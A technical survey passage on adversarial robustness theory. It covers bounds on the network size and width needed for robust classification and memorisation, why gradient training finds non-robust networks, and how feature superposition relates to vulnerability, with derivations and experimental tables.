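Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, looks for tasks where a simple classifier can be accurate but only a more complex one can be robust. In his first example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the input's d coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49.

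A linear rule adds up the coordinates and outputs the sign of the sum. For d = 100,000 and y = +1, the sum averages 2,000 and typically varies by about 316, so the rule misclassifies fewer than one input in a billion. Random noise of up to 0.5 in each coordinate typically changes the sum by about 91. An attacker with ε = 0.5 under the ℓ∞ norm can lower every coordinate by 0.5, which lowers the sum by 50,000.

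Other linear rules don't solve the problem. If a rule has weights a₁, a₂, …, its average score in favour of the correct class is at most 0.02 × (|a₁| + |a₂| + …), while the attacker can lower the score by ε × (|a₁| + |a₂| + …). A rule that uses a single coordinate keeps its accuracy under attack, but is only 51% accurate. Using more coordinates makes a linear rule more accurate but less robust. Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in practice may likewise come from the limits of current classifiers rather than from the task.

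Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding them up undoes the attack. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate can do the rounding, so the robust classifier here uses 2d neurons instead of a single linear function.

In Nakkiran's other example, robustness requires an exponentially larger classifier. The input contains a string z of random bits and one extra coordinate equal to ε × g(z), where g(z) is the label, either 0 or 1. A classifier that reads the extra coordinate is always right. But an attacker can erase that coordinate, and the classifier then has to compute g from the bits, which it can recover by rounding if ε is below 0.5. If g is a random function of 100 bits, it's essentially a table of 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated entries, and no program of reasonable size can do much better than guessing. Nakkiran also gives a version that spreads the label information over many coordinates, so that every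 coordinate has the same distribution and random noise rarely destroys that information.

He concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature. To explain why current networks are fragile, g would only have to be too hard for networks of their size. The example proves that this is possible, but not that photographs have this structure.

Robustness can also require more data, which is a separate requirement from a larger classifier. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved that, for a simple Gaussian task with d-dimensional inputs, learning a robust classifier can take about √d times as many examples as learning an accurate one.

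### Fitting a training set robustly

Robust memorisation means giving the correct label everywhere within a distance ε of each of n training points. This is harder when the classes are closer together. Let ρ be ε divided by half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. (In the previous section, ρ was a distance, but here it is a ratio.) At ρ = 0, the network only has to fit the training points. At ρ = 1, the regions around two differently labelled points touch, so no continuous function can fit both.

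Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) showed in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that, without robustness, about √n parameters can memorise n points, up to logarithmic factors. A ReLU network with p parameters has a VC dimension at most of order p², so fewer than about √n parameters can't be enough for arbitrary labels. Storing n arbitrary binary labels takes n bits, so each of the √n weights needs about √n bits of precision.

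Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that a model family able to robustly fit any n points has a VC dimension of at least order nd. Some architectures that can fit any n points without robustness have a VC dimension of only order n log n.

The factor d already appears with two training points. Let s be any list of d signs, such as (1, −1, 1), and suppose there is a positive training point at s and a negative one at −s. They are 2√d apart. Let eⱼ be the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. It is √(d − 1) from whichever training point has +1 in that position. If ε is slightly more than √(d − 1), the network must therefore label eⱼ positive when the jth sign is +1 and negative when it is −1. Varying s produces every possible labelling of these d vectors, so the VC dimension is at least d. With n/2 such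 pairs placed far apart, it is at least nd/2.

Combined with the limit of order p² on the VC dimension, this means that robust memorisation takes at least about √(nd) parameters. But ε had to be almost as large as possible. In the argument, ρ is just above √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.995 for d = 100. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, extended the argument to smaller perturbations by using fewer of the vectors eⱼ, and obtained a bound of order

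√( n / (1 − ρ²) )

At ρ = 0.5, this is only 15% more than the √n needed without robustness.

Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the width of the first hidden layer, and this bound rises much earlier. They take d + 1 training points: the origin, with one label, and the vectors e₁ to e_d, with the other. The sum of the coordinates is a single linear function that separates the two classes, since it equals 1 at each eⱼ and 0 at the origin.

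A first layer with w neurons computes only w weighted sums of the input. If w is less than d, some changes to the input leave all w sums the same, so they don't affect the network's output. These changes form a subspace of at least d − w dimensions. The squared distances from e₁, e₂, … , e_d to this subspace add up to at most w, so at least one of the vectors lies within √(w/d) of it.

The origin and each eⱼ are a distance of 1 apart, so the attacker can move each by ρ/2. If some eⱼ is closer than ρ to an invisible change, the attacker can move that eⱼ and the origin so that the first layer gives the same output for both. To prevent this, the network needs

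w ≥ ρ²d

With n points in d dimensions, the width must be at least ρ² times the smaller of n − 1 and d. When n − 1 is at least d, this bound is ρ²d. For d = 784 and ρ = 0.5, that is 196 neurons, even though one linear function is enough without robustness. The bound is exact at ρ = 1/√d, where ρ²d equals 1, because a single neuron that sums the coordinates protects every point up to that value of ρ.

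For ℓ∞ perturbations, the width must be at least the smaller of n − 1 and d when ρ exceeds 0.5. This strengthens a result in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* by Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024).

Each first-layer neuron has d weights, so the width bound also requires about ρ²d² parameters when n is larger than d. The table combines this parameter bound with the VC bound for n = 10,000 and d = 100, and compares the result with the number of parameters that Kim and colleagues prove sufficient under the ℓ2 norm. It omits constants and logarithms.

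| ρ | Parameters that some training sets require | Parameters that are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 1,100 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,700 | 6.3 million |
| 0.99 | 10,600 | 96 million |

For very small ρ, robustness therefore requires almost no increase in network size. For large ρ, the two bounds differ by a factor of thousands, so nobody knows how large a network robustness requires in this example. Kim and colleagues close the gap, up to logarithmic factors, when d is at least comparable to n.

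The sufficient networks first project the inputs onto m dimensions. This shrinks the distances between training points by a factor of about √(m/d), but doesn't shrink the longest perturbations. The regions around differently labelled points stay apart if m is at least a constant times ρ²d. For tiny perturbations, about log n dimensions are enough. The network can then divide the projected space into numbered cells, each containing points of only one class, and memorise the cells' labels with about √n parameters. At ρ = 0.001 in the table, some perturbed points cross the cell boundaries, so the guarantee allows errors on an arbitrarily small share of each region. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) also proves that a narrow network is enough for perturbations within a limited radius.

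For larger ρ, every layer needs a width of about ρ²d and therefore has about ρ⁴d² weights. The network needs roughly one layer for each of the n training points, so it has roughly nρ⁴d² parameters.

This count includes weights equal to zero. Yu and colleagues count only non-zero weights, and their network needs (n − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 of them for any ρ below 1 under the ℓ∞ norm. The network builds one function for each training point and outputs the largest of these functions. Each function equals its point's label, a positive number, throughout the region the attacker can reach, and falls to zero or below before the region around any point with a different label. For MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the network would have about 565 million non-zero weights. If zeros count, the total is about 660 billion, because the network has 120,001 layers and a width of 2,353. As ρ approaches 1,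 the functions must fall more steeply, and the size of the weights grows without limit.

Finding the smallest robust network is harder than building a large one. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer network with two neurons can robustly memorise a given dataset with a given ε.

Under the universal law, a smooth fit to noisy labels requires about nd parameters when the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Robust memorisation is a different problem, for which nd is so far only an upper bound on the number of non-zero weights.

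### Robustness on new inputs

A network that is robust at every training point can still fail at new inputs. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that about nd parameters are enough for perfect robust accuracy on n training points if ρ is below 0.5. Robust accuracy on new inputs can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even when the classes are well separated and a linear function divides them perfectly.

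Their example uses a grid of points in which each of the first d − 1 coordinates can take K values, say 10, spaced 0.1 apart. Every grid point gets an arbitrary label, and the last coordinate is slightly above 0.5 for positive points and slightly below 0.5 for negative ones. A classifier that checks whether the last coordinate is above 0.5 is always right. But an attacker with ε = 0.04 can move any point's last coordinate to 0.5, so that coordinate no longer reveals the label. A robust network has to determine each grid point's label from the other coordinates, and for d = 11 there are 10 billion grid points.

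Li and colleagues turn this into a bound on parameters by considering every possible labelling of the grid. Suppose M parameters were always enough for perfect robust accuracy. The networks for different labellings might have different architectures, but a single network with about M³ parameters can contain them all. It could label the K^(d − 1) grid points in every possible way, so its VC dimension would be at least K^(d − 1). The VC dimension is also at most of order (M³)² = M⁶, so M must be at least about

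K^((d − 1)/6)

For K = 10 and d = 784, this is more than 10¹³⁰. For d = 11 it's only about 46, so the bound is far from useful in low dimensions. A counting argument extends the bound to networks that are allowed some errors, showing that for some labellings every smaller network has a robust test error above a fixed constant. The result also holds for other models whose VC dimension is at most a fixed power of the number of parameters.

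The grid has the same structure as Nakkiran's hard function: a weak clue reveals the label, and without the clue the labels are arbitrary. The labels contain no noise, since each input has only one correct label, but a robust classifier has to memorise them as if they were random. Also, no realistic training set could contain enough of the grid to reveal these labels. The concentric spheres have a simple rule, so a small network can classify them robustly. Photographs probably lie in between. People recognise them without memorising arbitrary labels, but nobody has written down a simple rule for doing so.

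Li and colleagues mention measurements by Yang and colleagues (2020), who found that the classes in real datasets tend to be well separated and that the usual perturbations are often much smaller than the separation. In such cases a smooth robust classifier always exists. If A and B are the two classes, one such classifier is

f(x) = (distance to B − distance to A) / (distance to B + distance to A)

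If two classes A and B are at least 2s apart, a function f based on an input's distances to A and B can have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s and classify every input correctly under any perturbation smaller than s. Yang and colleagues concluded that robustness is not inherently difficult and that networks lack it because of current training methods. Li and colleagues reply that a small network may be unable to compute f, despite its small Lipschitz constant, because the distances depend on the detailed shapes of A and B.

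Robustness requires fewer parameters if the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface in the d-dimensional input space, where k is much smaller than d. Under some conditions on the surface, Li and colleagues prove that a network can reach perfect robust accuracy with a number of parameters exponential in about k log d. They also prove a lower bound exponential in k. They cite work that compressed the 784 pixels of MNIST digits to about 10 numbers. With k = 10, d = 784 and classes 0.05 apart under the ℓ∞ norm, the lower bound is only about 60 parameters, ignoring constants.

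The sufficient number applies to attackers who stay on the surface, but an attacker who can change pixels freely has no reason to stay there. In experiments with two circles placed in spaces of up to 501 dimensions, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that 88% to 97% of adversarial perturbations, depending on the dimension, were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circles. A network that is robust only along the surface would have no protection against these perturbations.

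### When training misses a robust network

Even when a network is large enough to be robust, training may not find weights that make it robust. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove this for two-layer ReLU networks trained without adversarial training. The proof assumes that the training points lie on a sphere of radius √d and that every pair is nearly perpendicular.

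A robust network for these points needs only one neuron per training point. Each neuron's weights are aligned with its own training point, and its threshold is high enough that it stays off at all the others. The one neuron that is on at a training point outputs the correct label. If every inner product between two training points is at most cd in absolute value, no perturbation smaller than (1 − c)√d/4 can change an answer. For d = 10,000 and almost perpendicular points, this bound is about 25, while the points are about 141 apart.

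Vardi and colleagues then analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With the logistic loss, a common classification loss, the weights keep growing after the network classifies every training point correctly, but their direction converges. Earlier work showed that this direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the maximum-margin problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 in favour of its own label.

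For a linear classifier, small weights with a fixed score put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. This isn't true of two-layer networks. In the solutions that satisfy the first-order conditions, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of many training points. The attacker can therefore use a perturbation in the direction

y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ

which contains a small component along every training point. The effects of these components on a neuron add up. Subtracting the perturbation from any positive training point makes the network call it negative, and adding it to any negative point makes the network call it positive. If neither class is rare, the length of the perturbation is of order √(d/n).

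With d = 10,000 and n = 1,600 almost perpendicular points, √(d/n) is 2.5. Constants aside, this is a tenth of the perturbation that the hand-built network can withstand. The result holds for every width, so adding neurons doesn't help. The same perturbation works on every training point and on every two-layer network that gradient flow can reach with this dataset. Researchers have also observed in practice that one perturbation often fools a network on many inputs, and that perturbations made for one network often fool others.

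The proof requires a small dataset. The number of points n can be at most a fixed fraction of the dimension d if the points are almost perpendicular, and at most √d, up to a logarithmic factor, if they are random points on the sphere. An extension allows larger datasets if few of the points have exactly the minimum score. In the paper's experiments, the same perturbation changed almost all the labels even when n was much larger than d, and the network's width didn't affect the size of the perturbation needed.

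Bombari and colleagues studied random features models, in which the first layer is fixed. Here training can change every weight, and the network still ends up fragile, so a fixed first layer is not the only reason extra neurons can fail to help.

With adversarial training, wide networks can provably reach a low robust loss on their training points. Gao and colleagues show that adversarial training of a wide enough network gets close to the best robust loss available near its starting weights. The required width grows as the 16th power of the number of layers and the inverse seventh power of the permitted gap from the best loss. Their proof that robust weights exist near the starting weights needs a width exponential in d. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduces this to a width polynomial in d, under assumptions about the data.

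The proofs of these theorems require the stated widths, but training may succeed with much smaller ones. Extra width can still plausibly help training find robust weights, even when a narrower network could be robust.

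## Why would superposition make robustness cost width?

In the superposition account, robustness requires greater width (the number of hidden dimensions, m) because a network needs more dimensions to store the same features with less interference. Unlike the universal law, this account doesn't require noisy labels.

### The attack on the toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on toy networks trained to reproduce their input. The input is a list of F feature strengths, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies this list by a matrix to get m hidden values. It then multiplies the hidden values by the matrix's transpose, adds a bias to each result and applies a ReLU.

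If every feature has its own dimension, the first output depends only on the first input, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights look more like (1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, …). This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active. But an attacker can raise every feature with a positive weight and lower every feature with a negative weight, so that all the small contributions increase the output.

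Ignoring the ReLU, the perturbation of a given ℓ2 length that changes an output most is proportional to that output's weights. Elhage and colleagues computed this perturbation for each feature, up to 10% of the average input's length, and used whichever one did the most damage. They had first tried to find attacks by gradient descent, but that worked badly when the features were very sparse, because the ReLUs were off 99% of the time and gave no gradient.

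As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025) replicated this result in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* and found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and features per dimension.

More training data would not necessarily help. When features are sparse, superposition gives the lowest average error even with unlimited data, so a perfectly trained toy network would still be vulnerable. Elhage and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as long as the input.

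"Toy Models of Superposition" leaves open how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are convincing explanations that don't involve it. But it points out that if superposition is responsible, robust networks should perform worse, because they would have to represent fewer features.

### Less superposition, less capacity

Gorton and Lewis describe this as a loss of capacity. Superposition lets a network behave like a much larger network in which few neurons are active at a time. If a network has to reduce superposition to become robust, it loses some of that extra capacity. They propose that this explains why adversarial training is difficult and lowers accuracy on unchanged inputs.

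"Capacity" here means the number of features a network can represent. The argument also depends on superposition being a main cause of adversarial vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis say they can't measure how much it contributes in real networks, because they have no way to change superposition directly there.

The toy experiments kept the number of hidden dimensions at 20 and varied the number of stored features. They therefore show that storing more features in the same space makes a network more vulnerable. They don't test whether a wider network with the same features would be less vulnerable, but there is a simple mathematical reason to expect that it would.

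### How much width robustness costs

Neither paper gives a formula for the extra width that robustness requires, so this section derives one for linear readouts.

Let vᵢ again be the direction of feature i, with length 1. An attacker changes the feature strengths by δ₁, δ₂, … , δ_F, and this list of changes has an ℓ2 length of at most ε. The linear readout of feature j then changes by

δ₁(vⱼ · v₁) + δ₂(vⱼ · v₂) + … + δ_F(vⱼ · v_F)

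The attacker gets the largest change by making each δᵢ proportional to vⱼ · vᵢ, as in the attack on the toy networks. The change is then ε√Sⱼ, where

Sⱼ = (vⱼ · v₁)² + (vⱼ · v₂)² + … + (vⱼ · v_F)²

If all the directions are perpendicular, the only non-zero term is the feature's inner product with itself, so Sⱼ = 1 and the readout changes by at most ε.

When F is larger than m, the Welch bound limits how small the values of Sⱼ can be. L. R. Welch published it in 1974 for designing radio signals that interfere little with one another. It states that

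S₁ + S₂ + … + S_F ≥ F²/m

Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009) give a short proof in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*. All the inner products form an F × F matrix whose diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to F. At most m eigenvalues are non-zero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues equal F/m. The minimum is therefore m × (F/m)² = F²/m.

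The average Sⱼ is therefore at least F/m, and at least one feature has an Sⱼ this large. An attacker can change that feature's readout by at least

ε√(F/m)

Part of this change reflects a real change in feature j, because the attacker changes that feature too. If the attacker doesn't change feature j, the feature's own term drops out of Sⱼ, but the false signal from the other features can still reach ε√(F/m − 1) for at least one j. The table gives both values for F = 100.

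| Hidden dimensions m | Features per dimension | Change in the most vulnerable readout, at least | False signal with the feature itself unchanged, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 2.24ε | 2.00ε |
| 50 | 2 | 1.41ε | 1.00ε |
| 80 | 1.25 | 1.12ε | 0.50ε |
| 100 | 1 | ε | 0 |

Halving the first of these changes takes four times as many hidden dimensions because of the square root. Eliminating the false signal takes one dimension per feature.

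These are the lowest possible values, and in uneven arrangements some readouts are more vulnerable. Datta and colleagues show that the directions reach the Welch bound only if they form a tight frame, meaning they cover all dimensions equally. The earlier triangle of three features in two dimensions is an example, with Sⱼ = 3/2 for each feature.

Random perturbations do much less damage than an attack. In a tight frame, a random perturbation of length ε typically changes a readout by about ε/√m. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is 0.22ε, a tenth of the change an attacker can cause.

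The bound still holds if a feature is read along a direction other than vⱼ, as long as a feature of strength 1 still gives a readout of 1. The matrix of inner products then still has ones on its diagonal and rank at most m, which is enough to prove the bound.

The size of the effect depends on how we measure the perturbation. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can change every feature by ε at once, which can change some readout by at least εF/m, or 5ε for 100 features in 20 dimensions. If all pairs of features overlapped equally, each overlap would be 0.20 in size and the change would be about 21ε. Under the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to ε, no readout can change by more than ε, with or without superposition.

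### What compressed sensing guarantees

A network with more layers might decode the hidden values better than a linear readout does. Compressed sensing studies how well the best decoders can recover a long list of numbers from a few linear measurements when most of the numbers are zero. For a network in superposition, the numbers are the F feature strengths and the measurements are the m hidden values.

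If at most k features are active, 2k dimensions are enough, in principle, to recover every input exactly, as Cohen, Dahmen and DeVore (2009) explain in *Compressed Sensing and Best k-Term Approximation*. This works when any 2k columns of the encoding matrix are linearly independent. The difference between two distinct inputs has at most 2k non-zero entries, so the matrix can't map it to zero, and the two inputs can't have the same hidden values.

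Recovery with so few dimensions is numerically unstable. Stable recovery needs a matrix that roughly preserves the length of every sparse input, and on the order of k log(F/k) dimensions, where F is the number of features and k is the number active at a time. The decoder can then choose, from all the feature lists that would produce the observed hidden values, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For a million features with ten active at a time, k log(F/k) is only about 115.

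Once a matrix has the required property, these guarantees cover every sparse input, including ones that an attacker has chosen. An attacker who changes only a few features therefore gains nothing from superposition if the decoder is good enough. Gorton and Lewis are not quite right that compressed sensing theory guarantees recovery only with high probability and under random conditions, because the randomness is in the known ways of constructing a suitable matrix.

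The attack on the toy networks changes many features slightly, so the perturbed input is no longer sparse. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives a guarantee for such inputs. The ℓ2 error is at most a constant times

(sum of the absolute values of all but the k largest entries) / √k

If an attacker spreads a perturbation of length ε evenly over F features, the absolute values of its entries add up to ε√F. The guarantee then allows an error of about ε√(F/k), up to a constant. For a million features and k = 10, this is about 316ε. When m is of order k log(F/k), the allowed error is again about ε√(F/m), apart from a factor of √log(F/k).

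*Flavors of Compressive Sensing* describes another view, in which the non-sparse part of an input is treated as measurement error added to the hidden values of a sparse input. In a tight frame, encoding can lengthen a perturbation by a factor of √(F/m), so the amplification happens before decoding. An attacker who could change the hidden vector directly by a length of ε would change a linear readout by at most ε, however many features the network had stored.

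Compressed sensing also limits how many features a network can store. If each feature is active with probability q, about qF features are active at once, so m must be at least of order Fq log(1/q), according to Elhage and colleagues. Leaving out constants, a network can store about 22 features per dimension if each is active 1% of the time, and about 145 if each is active 0.1% of the time. The corresponding values of √(F/m) are 4.7 and 12. The rarer the features are, the more dimensions a network can save on ordinary inputs, and the more it would have to add to become robust without losing any features.

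### Why a better decoder is not enough

Cohen and colleagues also ask when a decoder can satisfy a stronger guarantee, called ℓ2 instance optimality. It requires that, for every input, the ℓ2 error be at most C times the ℓ2 length of what remains after removing the input's k largest entries. Under this guarantee, adding a spread-out perturbation of length ε to a k-sparse input could not cause an error larger than Cε.

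They prove that, even for k = 1, this requires

m ≥ F/C²

for any decoder, including non-linear ones. If C is to stay fixed, the number of hidden dimensions has to grow in proportion to the number of features. With C = 2, a million features need at least 250,000 dimensions. *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (2020) confirms that ℓ2 instance optimality is impossible unless the number of measurements is proportional to the length of the list. The theorem can also be written as C ≥ √(F/m), the same expression as in the calculation for linear readouts.

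The proof uses changes to the input that leave all the hidden values the same. Each such change has two parts, its entry for feature j and the rest. These parts cancel in the hidden layer, so an input containing only the rest produces the same hidden values as an input containing only the feature j entry with its sign flipped. The guarantee requires the decoder to recover the single-feature input exactly, so the decoder gives that same output when the input is the rest. Its error is then the length of the whole change, which the guarantee limits to C times the length of the rest.

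So no invisible change can be concentrated too heavily in one feature. But the invisible changes form a subspace of at least F − m dimensions. Summing the limit on concentration over all F features shows that it can hold only if F is at most C²m.

The same reasoning applies to the simpler task of deciding whether a single feature is on or off. The following example is not from Cohen and colleagues' paper. Suppose a network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions in a tight frame. In one input, only feature j is on, with strength 1, and in another, every feature is off. An attacker can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of 0.22 so that both produce the same hidden values, which means no decoder can tell them apart. Feature j then has strength 0.9 in the first input and 0.1 in the second, and the other 99 features have typically changed by about 0.02 each.

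In general, the shortest input change that affects the hidden values in the same way as switching on feature j is the part of feature j that the hidden layer can detect. Across all F features, the squared lengths of these parts sum to at most m, so at least one part has length √(m/F) or less. Given two inputs that differ only in whether that feature is on, an attacker can shift each by half this length so that both produce the same hidden values. A perturbation of length ½√(m/F) is therefore enough to prevent any decoder from telling whether the feature is on, compared with ½ if every feature has its own dimension, which is again a ratio of √(F/m).

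In a tight frame, a linear readout with a cut-off at 0.5 distinguishes these two inputs under any shorter perturbation, and a non-linear decoder can't do better on this task.

The requirement becomes much weaker if the guarantee can fail for a few inputs. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for inputs drawn from any fixed distribution, some matrix with on the order of k log(F/m) dimensions allows accurate recovery with high probability. They call the inputs where recovery fails "pathological signals". These may almost never occur by chance, but an attacker who knows the network's weights can search for them. So a network can recover its features accurately on ordinary inputs and still be vulnerable to attack.

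### When the cost in width is smaller

A classifier may not need to recover all the features, and the bound applies only to the most vulnerable ones. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, a network could give ten important features a dimension each and have the other 90 share the remaining ten. √(F/m) would be 3 for those 90, but the ten important features would be free of interference. If the classifier's answer depended only on those ten, superposition among the others would not make it less robust.

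ReLU thresholds also change the linear estimate. In the table's first row, the false signal is 2.00ε in a tight frame, so a threshold of 0.2 blocks it for ε up to 0.1. But that threshold also deletes any real feature with a strength below 0.2, and it doesn't protect features well above 0.2, because the ReLU passes on changes to them in full.

The attack usually has to push some absent features below zero. If the features come from an earlier ReLU, their strengths can't be negative, so the attacker can only raise the absent ones, which weakens the attack. But Gorton and Lewis argue that the damage accumulates over several layers, because false features in one layer become inputs to the next. The calculation for a single linear readout doesn't show which effect is larger in a deep network.

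In the formula, ε is the size of the change to the features. The toy network's inputs are the features themselves, so an attacker can change each one separately. With an image classifier, the attacker changes pixels instead. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so if a network represents 10,000 features, the attacker can't control them all independently. The most damaging combination of small feature changes may be impossible to produce. But the earlier layers may also turn a small pixel change into a large feature change.

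A network can also become more robust at the same width by representing fewer features. With 20 hidden dimensions, it could keep 20 of the 100 features and give each its own dimension. Those 20 features would not interfere with one another, but the network would lose the information in the other 80. The more useful those 80 features are, the more accuracy it would lose. The argument from superposition therefore implies that robustness requires more width only if the network has to keep the features it would otherwise drop.

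## What happens to superposition and robustness when capacity is varied?

In toy networks, robust accuracy falls when more features share the same hidden dimensions, as the superposition account predicts. Image classifiers fit the account less well. Widening the bottleneck at the end of a vision transformer hardly changed its accuracy under attack, and adversarial training made wide networks use more features, not fewer.

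### More classes in the same number of dimensions

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could calculate the true label of any perturbed input. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, divided into one block per class. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network maps the input linearly to m hidden dimensions and then linearly to one score per class, so each class is a feature with its own direction. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer while the true label stays the same.

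When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, the researchers found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts, at any perturbation size they tried. The network learns perpendicular directions for the classes, so each class's score depends only on its own block. To change the network's answer, an attacker has to make another block's sum the largest, which also changes the true label.

They then fixed the number of hidden dimensions at two or five and added classes. An independent replication trained the networks four times as long. It also attacked them from several random starting points, a setting that the paper describes but its released code omits. The table gives robust accuracy for perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 0.2.

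| Classes | Hidden dimensions | Classes per dimension | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 98.7% | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 15 | 5 | 3 | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 33.5% | 30.1% |

At each width, robust accuracy falls steadily as the number of classes rises. Superposition may not explain all of this fall, because adding classes makes the task harder even without superposition. Robust accuracy is lower for five classes in five dimensions than for two classes in two dimensions, although neither network needs superposition.

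Task difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the difference in robustness. Ten classes in five dimensions should be a harder task than eight classes in two, yet the network with ten classes is far more robust (87.2% against 11.1% in the original, 70.5% against 18.7% in the replication). The number of parameters doesn't explain the pattern either. For a fixed block size, the parameter count is proportional to the number of classes times the number of hidden dimensions, so going from two to eight classes in two dimensions quadruples it, yet robust accuracy falls sharply.

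In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of classes and dimensions fixed but forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, which is good evidence that attackers use the overlaps between directions.

The ratio of classes to dimensions doesn't fully determine robustness. The estimate √(F/m) is the same for eight classes in two dimensions as for 20 in five, but the five-dimensional network was more robust in both the original study and the replication. One likely reason is that eight directions in a plane can't all be more than 45 degrees apart, while 20 directions in five dimensions can all be at least 60 degrees apart. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that extra width improves robustness even at a fixed ratio. But their results contradict this at one class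 per dimension, and the replication's results contradict it at two.

### Widening the last layer of an image classifier

The results differ for vision transformers. Stevinson and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, and varied the width of the bottleneck just before the ten class scores. They attacked the networks with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255, and separately tested them on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise.

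| Bottleneck dimensions | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on corrupted images | Correlation between attack and geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 0.16 |

The paper's main result is the correlation in the last column. For each successful attack, the researchers estimated how much the perturbation raises each class's score and measured how closely each class's direction in the bottleneck lines up with the shift from the correct class to the wrong one. They then correlated the two sets of values across the other eight classes, leaving out the correct and wrong classes because the attack largely fixes their values.

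A correlation of 0.89 means that an attack's side effects on the other classes are largely predictable from the geometry of the last layer. It doesn't measure how easily attacks succeed, since the calculation leaves out failed attacks. It also doesn't measure how much width a robust network would need.

Part of the fall from 0.89 to 0.16 would happen even if the networks stayed equally vulnerable. In two dimensions, ten class directions overlap heavily, so any movement in the bottleneck changes most of the scores in a fixed pattern. In ten dimensions, the other eight directions can be almost perpendicular to the attack. When they are, the second list contains only values near zero, with little pattern to predict.

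Accuracy under attack, which is more relevant to capacity, rose by only 2.3 points when every class had its own dimension, while accuracy on unchanged images rose by more than 30. Under attack, the widest network kept about 15% of its accuracy on unchanged images, compared with 20% for the narrowest.

Stevinson and colleagues use these results to argue that the vulnerability isn't a side effect of low capacity, because if it were, it should have varied with accuracy on corrupted images. But the results also show that removing compression from the last layer is not enough to make a classifier robust. The earlier layers kept the same width throughout and may still have had plenty of superposition. The paper claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

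A layer can also use fewer dimensions than it has. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers without a bottleneck and increased weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The layer before the class scores always had 384 dimensions, but 95% of the variation in its activations lay along 29 directions with the weakest penalty and six with the strongest. As the penalty increased, the correlation between attacks and geometry rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Adding dimensions may therefore do little to reduce interference if training leaves them unused.

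Larger networks may also use their extra dimensions to represent more features. Stevinson and colleagues expect this of language models, because internet text contains a long tail of rare but useful concepts. The number of features per dimension and the resulting interference could then stay high at any size.

### Adversarial training at a fixed width

If overlapping features make a network vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce the overlap. Gorton and Lewis tested this on the toy network that reproduces its input, with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. They trained networks at 30 levels of sparsity, once normally and once on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs. The perturbations were 10% as long as the input.

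At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair that the researchers examined closely, features interfered with each other about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

The number of features per dimension again didn't fully explain vulnerability. Robust networks were often more robust than expected from the number of features they stored. Vulnerability also dipped when the features formed antipodal pairs, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others. This is compatible with the √(F/m) estimate, which is a minimum that antipodal pairs reach exactly.

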